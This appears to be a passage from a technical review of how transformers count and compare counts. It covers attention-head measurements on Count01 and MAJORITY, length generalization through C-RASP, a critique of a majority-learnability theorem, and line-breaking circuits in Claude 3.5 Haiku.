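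MAJORITY is also outside AC⁰, so the same argument would show that transformers with this kind of rounding cannot solve it for long texts. The rounding rule in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* leaves the sums inside attention exact, and with it one layer can solve MAJORITY at every length. Transformers without positional encodings still cannot solve PARITY under that rule.

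## Checking what trained transformers do

A hand-built head proves that a single weighted average can compare two counts, but whether a trained head does the same has to be measured. Zsámboki and colleagues made detailed measurements on Count01. Others have studied how transformers learn to solve MAJORITY, how well trained models handle longer inputs, and how a production language model compares a running count with a limit.

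### Tests for a counting head

The simplest test is to read the attention weights. In a one-layer model without positional encodings, the ratio between the weights of two token types is the same in every text. Two ratios therefore describe how a Count01 head treats the digits: the weight of a 0 over that of a 1, and the weight of a 0 over that of a 2. If the head compares 0s with 1s, the first ratio should be near 1 and the second should be large. In a model with positional encodings, a token's logit may also depend on its position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* tests for this by reordering the input and checking whether a head's attention moves with the symbols (a symbolic head) or stays at the same positions (a positional head).

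The weights alone don't show whether a head's output contains the answer. To test this, Zsámboki and colleagues recorded each head's output at the equals sign, fitted a linear separator to the outputs for the training texts, and applied it to the test texts. They call the share of test texts it classifies correctly the head's separation accuracy. They also measured learned accuracy, which is the model's accuracy with its own output layer and all other heads set to zero. If a head has high separation accuracy but low learned accuracy, its output contains the answer, but the output layer doesn't extract it from that head alone.

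Both measures show only that the answer and the output are correlated. To test whether the attention pattern causes good or bad performance, the researchers overwrote the attention weights of a trained head, left its values unchanged, and measured separation accuracy again.

### About half the heads make the comparison

The data consisted of 7,000 training, 1,500 validation and 1,500 test texts, with the number of each digit drawn at random.

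| Texts | Number of 0s and of 1s | Number of 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 to 100 each | 0 to 100 |
| Validation | 101 to 150 each | 0 to 150 |
| Test | 151 to 200 each | 0 to 200 |

The longest training text has 300 digits, and even the shortest possible test text has 302. The main model had one layer, no feed-forward network, 16 heads and 32-dimensional embeddings, so each head output a pair of numbers. In this setup, training almost always led to near-perfect test accuracy.

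About half of the 16 heads had a separation accuracy above 98%. Around 40% scored close to chance, and the few others were in between. The successful heads gave 0s and 1s nearly equal weight and gave 2s less than a tenth of that weight.

A head that scores 98% could still be systematically wrong on close counts. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) points out that in MAJORITY, changing one symbol can flip the answer only if the string is nearly balanced. If the test counts are uniformly distributed, the 1s lead by exactly one in about 29 of the 1,500 test texts, so getting all of these wrong would lower the score by only about two percentage points. A test of whether a head compares counts should therefore include many near-ties.

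The failed heads went wrong in two ways. One head gave a 0 about 4,900 times the weight of a 1, so its outputs were nearly equal to the value of the 0s, except on 73 training texts without any 0s. In exact arithmetic a separator could still work with this ratio, but this head also gave a 2 slightly more weight than a 1, so the 2s disturbed the small remaining signal. Its separation accuracy was 51%, the same as always answering 5.

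Another failed head gave a 0 about 70 times the weight of a 1 but only half the weight of a 2. Its output mostly reflected the ratio of 0s to 2s, which is irrelevant to the answer. It reached 53% accuracy.

In the experiment described earlier, editing the attention so that there was none to the 2s and a ratio of 0s to 1s between 0.1 and 10 made every head nearly perfect, including those that had failed. The failed heads' values were therefore good enough, and their attention weights had caused the failure.

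### Good heads that the output layer doesn't use alone

Measured by learned accuracy, 15 of the 16 heads scored 50% on their own, including those with near-perfect separation accuracy. The output layer adds up contributions from all heads, and most heads are strongly biased towards either 4 or 5. These biases balance in the full model, but a head on its own has the wrong threshold because the other heads' biases are missing. Groups of three or four heads reached almost perfect separation accuracy, but perfect learned accuracy required all 16.

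Zsámboki and colleagues trace the biases to the other half of the task, ending the text. After the model writes 4 or 5, each head's balance tips towards the end-of-sequence token. Across five training runs, 46% of heads could perform this step perfectly on their own.

The researchers conclude that the heads behave like an ensemble in which each head works on the whole counting problem. They also averaged the heads' separation accuracies, weighting each head by its influence on the output, and found that this average had a correlation of 0.72 with the full model's accuracy. This supports the conclusion only moderately, because the data points are successive checkpoints from four training runs.

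Fraknói tested the redundancy by pruning. Training started with 16 heads, and whenever validation accuracy reached 95%, Fraknói removed the half of the remaining heads with the lowest separation accuracy. Most runs ended with a single head. Of 100 pruned runs, 35 produced a model with perfect test accuracy on the comparison, against 34 for unpruned models and 26 for models with only one active head from the start. But the unpruned models did better at a threshold of 98%, which all 100 of them exceeded.

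Heads in other counting models do divide the work. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, an informal analysis, examines a two-layer model with 9,600 parameters that counts the distinct symbols among ten tokens. Each of the four second-layer heads handles its own group of symbols. Replacing a head's output with its average reduced accuracy to 0% on texts with symbols from that head's group, but left it at 100% on texts without them. One head counts by lowering its attention to BOS, which raises the predicted count by about one for each distinct symbol from its group that appears in the text.

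### Why attention to the 2s does harm

Fraknói notes that, in theory, a head doesn't have to ignore the 2s. As explained earlier, when values are pairs of numbers, a suitable separating line makes the 2s neutral unless the values of the three digits lie on one line. Yet in the editing experiments, accuracy fell as the weight on the 2s increased. The drop was small in Fraknói's experiments and larger in those of Zsámboki and colleagues.

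One likely cause is that the 2s crowd out the other digits. In a text with 100 digits of each kind, if a 2 weighs as much as a hundred 0s, the 2s take 98% of the attention. The outputs then lie close to the value of the 2s, and a lead of one moves the output 51 times less than it would without any 2s. The researchers fitted the separator with a support vector machine, which penalizes a steep boundary in favor of a wide gap between the two classes, so it may make a few errors where an exact line would make none.

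Small errors in the separator also matter more on the test texts. Suppose the fitted line slightly misses the neutral position, so that each 2 counts as a twentieth of a vote for "no". Under uniform counts, the head then gets about 2% of training texts wrong but about 8% of test texts, because test texts contain twice as many 2s and have smaller leads.

Unedited heads also have to offset the fixed votes of BOS and the equals sign, which the editing experiments removed. The separating line can cancel these votes if the 2s have a low logit. Otherwise, the line's angle and position must balance the 0s against the 1s and make the 2s neutral, which leaves neither free to cancel the votes. This may be why the successful heads had low logits for the 2s, although a neutral value would also have worked.

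### How often training finds a good head

Zsámboki and colleagues tested whether training can reach the hand-built Count01 solution. They trained many heads whose queries, keys and values were single numbers, and varied the embedding dimension and the number of heads trained together.

| Embedding dimension | Heads per model | Heads in total | At least 98% separation accuracy | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
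| 32 | 1 | 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 54% | 11% |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 64 | 6,400 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 64 | 1,920 | 0.3% | 0% |

The total in the last row doesn't match the reported 20 models, which would give 1,280 heads.

At dimension 32, 17 of 100 heads were perfect, compared with none of 650 at dimension 1. Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot reach the minimal embedding. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, since 650 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.5%.

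A one-number embedding is probably hard to train because, as in the hand-built head, it ties the logits to the values. Lowering the logit of the 2s also moves their value away from the threshold. A second dimension removes this conflict, but perfect heads were still rare at dimensions 2 and 4 and became more common only at 8 and above. The extra dimensions apparently make training easier even when the solution doesn't need them.

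Training heads together didn't help them individually. At dimension 2, heads trained alone were perfect 8.5 times as often as heads trained in groups of 64.

### The trained solution to MAJORITY

Elimadi's experiments in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* remove the 2s. Training with softmax gave each token a logit about 1.10 higher for its own type than for the other type, whereas the textbook solution has equal logits. A 1 therefore gives each 1 about three times the weight it gives each 0, and a 0 does the reverse. The model then averages the head's outputs over all query positions.

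Elimadi has no formal account of why training settles there, but a short calculation suggests one. Take a string of eleven symbols with six 1s, where each 1 has value 1 and each 0 has value 0. Uniform attention returns 6/11, or 0.545, at every position. With the threefold preference, attention returns 18/23 at each 1 and 6/21 at each 0. The average over all positions is then 0.557, which is a quarter farther from the threshold of 0.5.

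For a share p of 1s, a share q of 0s and a preference ratio r, the average exceeds p by

pq(r − 1)(p − q) / ((rp + q)(p + rq)).

When r is greater than 1, this extra term always has the same sign as p − q, so at every length it pushes the output further onto the correct side of the threshold. For fixed p and q, the term is largest at r = 1 + 1/√(pq). For a nearly balanced string, this r is about 3, which corresponds to a logit difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The trained models ended up very close to this difference, which gives nearly balanced strings the widest margin. If the model read the head at only a single position, this preference would not help, because the head's bias would depend on the last symbol.

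The choice of optimiser made a large difference. With one-number embeddings and training strings of length 11, Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter, reached perfect accuracy at length 301 in all ten runs. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did no better than chance at that embedding size, started to learn at 15 dimensions, and never got beyond about 95%. AdamW, a variant of Adam, had perfect accuracy up to 52 dimensions, but its average fell to 73.5% at 1,024, where six of ten runs failed. Elimadi does not report tuning the learning rate for each optimiser and size, so these differences may partly reflect the learning rates used.

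Elimadi also isolated the effect of ties, using models trained under five conditions and tested at length 100.

| Training strings | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 70.9% |
| Even length, balanced answers | 0% | 95.8% |
| Even length, balanced answers | 30% | 54.5% |
| Even length, 35% of one answer and 65% of the other | 0% | 95.8% |

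Without ties, the even length and the unequal answers did no harm. Elimadi argues that ties give the model no useful signal about the preference between types, and that their label conflicts with that preference. The misplaced threshold discussed earlier would also explain most of the table. About 8% of random strings of length 100 are ties. Training without ties doesn't determine which side of the threshold they fall on, and if half of the models got them wrong, average accuracy would be 96%. A model that always answered "no" would score 54%, almost the same as the models trained with 30% ties.

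This is one informal study of a tiny model, and its optimiser results in particular may not carry over to larger ones.

### When the relevant positions are hidden

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*. They state that gradient-based training cannot learn majority, even with exponentially many examples. In their theorem, the squared error stays close to 1, the same error a model would get by always outputting 0 when the correct answers are +1 and −1. Their setting differs from the experiments in several ways.

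| | Count01 and MAJORITY experiments | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols that count | all 0s and 1s | those at k hidden positions out of d |
| Attention logits depend on | the symbols | the positions only |
| Gradients | calculated from the training data | replaced by an average when they reveal too much about the hidden positions |

The version with hidden positions is a different task from Count01 because two identical symbols may differ in relevance, and the model has to learn from the answers which positions matter. In Count01, the symbol alone determines whether a token matters, so a head can treat all 2s alike.

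The replaced gradients are an even stronger assumption. The training data would give a different gradient for each possible set of hidden positions. If the true gradient is further than a fixed distance from the average over all these sets, the training algorithm in the theorem receives the average instead, which doesn't happen in real training.

The theorem also can't be correct as stated. Its proof adapts an argument about parity, where the answers for two different sets of positions are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues assume the same of majorities, but majorities over overlapping sets are correlated. For example, the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the majority of bits 1, 4 and 5 on 62.5% of strings, while uncorrelated majorities would agree on 50%.

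As a counterexample, suppose the hidden set contains half of all positions. For long strings, the majority over the whole string then matches the hidden majority about 75% of the time. A model that outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to the overall majority uses no information about which positions are in the hidden set, yet its squared error is about 0.75, well below the claimed bound.

With enough examples, a learner can also find majority's hidden positions one at a time. When there are 51 hidden positions, each agrees with the answer on about 55.6% of random strings, while every other position agrees on 50%. In parity, no single bit correlates with the answer when the set has more than one position, so a learner can't find the positions this way.

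Transformers can provably learn some related tasks. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that softmax attention can find a hidden set when training also supplies the intermediate answers, though its version of majority combines only two inputs at a time. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) covers tasks in which a one-layer transformer must average selected tokens. After T steps of gradient descent, the error is proportional to 1/T. In sparse token selection, one of these tasks, the query specifies the relevant positions, so the model doesn't have to discover them.

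MAJORITY may also be easier to learn than PARITY because it has far lower average sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers are biased towards functions of low sensitivity.

The order in which a model learns its parts can also matter. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studies a formal-language task with training strings of varying length. Gradient descent learned the output layer first, then the attention weights. The paper proves that one step on the output layer, one on the attention weights and further training of the output layer are enough to reach the best solution.

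### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

A trained head could work well at the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer texts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised form of training, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a program in C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons. If the program uses no information about positions, the transformer needs no positional encodings.

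MAJORITY and the comparison in Count01 each need only one comparison of two counts, so both meet this condition. Recognising strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols requires a version of C-RASP extended with functions of position that repeat at regular intervals. PARITY has no C-RASP program, and transformers have long had trouble with it.

Experimental results match this division. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises the original tests on a range of algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on the tasks that have programs in C-RASP extended by positional functions, but not on the others. The division also accounts for persistent errors on FlipFlop, a task in which the model has to recall the most recently stored bit.

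*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extends the tests to longer strings from many regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The pattern held across random initialisations. The table shows these results alongside those for the two counting tasks.

| Task | Training length | Longest test length | Result on longer inputs |
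|---|---|---|---|
| Count01, 16 heads | up to 300 digits | 600 digits | near-perfect in almost all runs |
| MAJORITY, Adam, one-number embeddings | 11 | 301 | 100% in ten runs |
| Regular languages in C-RASP | up to 200 | 500 | accuracy stays high |
| Regular languages outside C-RASP | up to 200 | 500 | accuracy falls with length |

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the idealised training as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge on the same algorithm. A developer can't learn from this guarantee how long the training strings must be, or whether Adam or SGD will find the algorithm.

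MAJORITY has a C-RASP program whether or not the strings include ties, but Elimadi's models trained on short strings with ties did badly at length 100. As shown earlier, a threshold of 0.54 fits the training data perfectly at length 12, but at length 200 the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.505. Longer strings therefore rule out wrong thresholds that short strings cannot, however many there are.

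*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) supports this more generally. Its bounds show that, for a fixed total number of training tokens, training on longer strings can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than training on more strings.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Large language models also compare counts without special training. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and predict a line break if the next word doesn't fit. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add each token's length to the count.

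The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The model represents the running count in several dimensions, not just as a single number that grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of its variation. Several heads build the curve together. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven in the first two layers account for 97%.

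The curve makes a comparison with the line width possible. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the attention logit would be their product, which simply grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle, by contrast, i and k can be angles. Rotating one of them by a fixed offset gives a dot product proportional to

cos(α(k − i − ε)),

where α is the angle per character. It is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. The curve in the model is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same.

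Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. The key comes from the previous newline token, which encodes the width of the line before it. The query comes from the current token and encodes the running count. The directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 before the head's query and key matrices act on them. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline as the end of the line approaches.

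A single boundary head can produce similar outputs at different distances. For example, the first of three heads in one layer can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The other two have different offsets and respond most strongly to changes in other ranges, so the sum of the three outputs separates all the relevant distances.

Later layers compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the predicted next word. The model stores these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

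One test of this account was to remove the directions that encode the count and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on its error for other tokens.

The other intervention changed the count itself. In one prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which doesn't fit. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that encodes 42 with the average for another count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the number of characters remaining had a similar effect.

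The hand-built Count01 head counts and compares in a single weighted average, whose value is its answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, earlier heads do the counting, and a boundary head uses its attention logits to compare the result with the line width. The newline serves as a reference, as BOS does when its weight sets a fixed number for a head to compare a count with. Unlike that number, the limit from the newline can change from one document to the next.

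The most similar hand-built construction is the lookup that finds a count by its position. It also uses a dot product that peaks where two numbers match, but its keys contain the square of the position and grow very large. The trained model's twisting curve keeps all vectors at similar lengths but is less precise. Probes that read the count after the second layer had a typical error of five characters, whereas the hand-built comparisons are exact in the cases their proofs cover.

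Later work suggests that the neatness of the curve doesn't limit performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned directly on line breaking had an average error of 4.6 characters. Fine-tuning the model to arrange its counts along an ideal helix made its curve match the helix better, but the error was 7.3 characters. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking setup on openly available models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.
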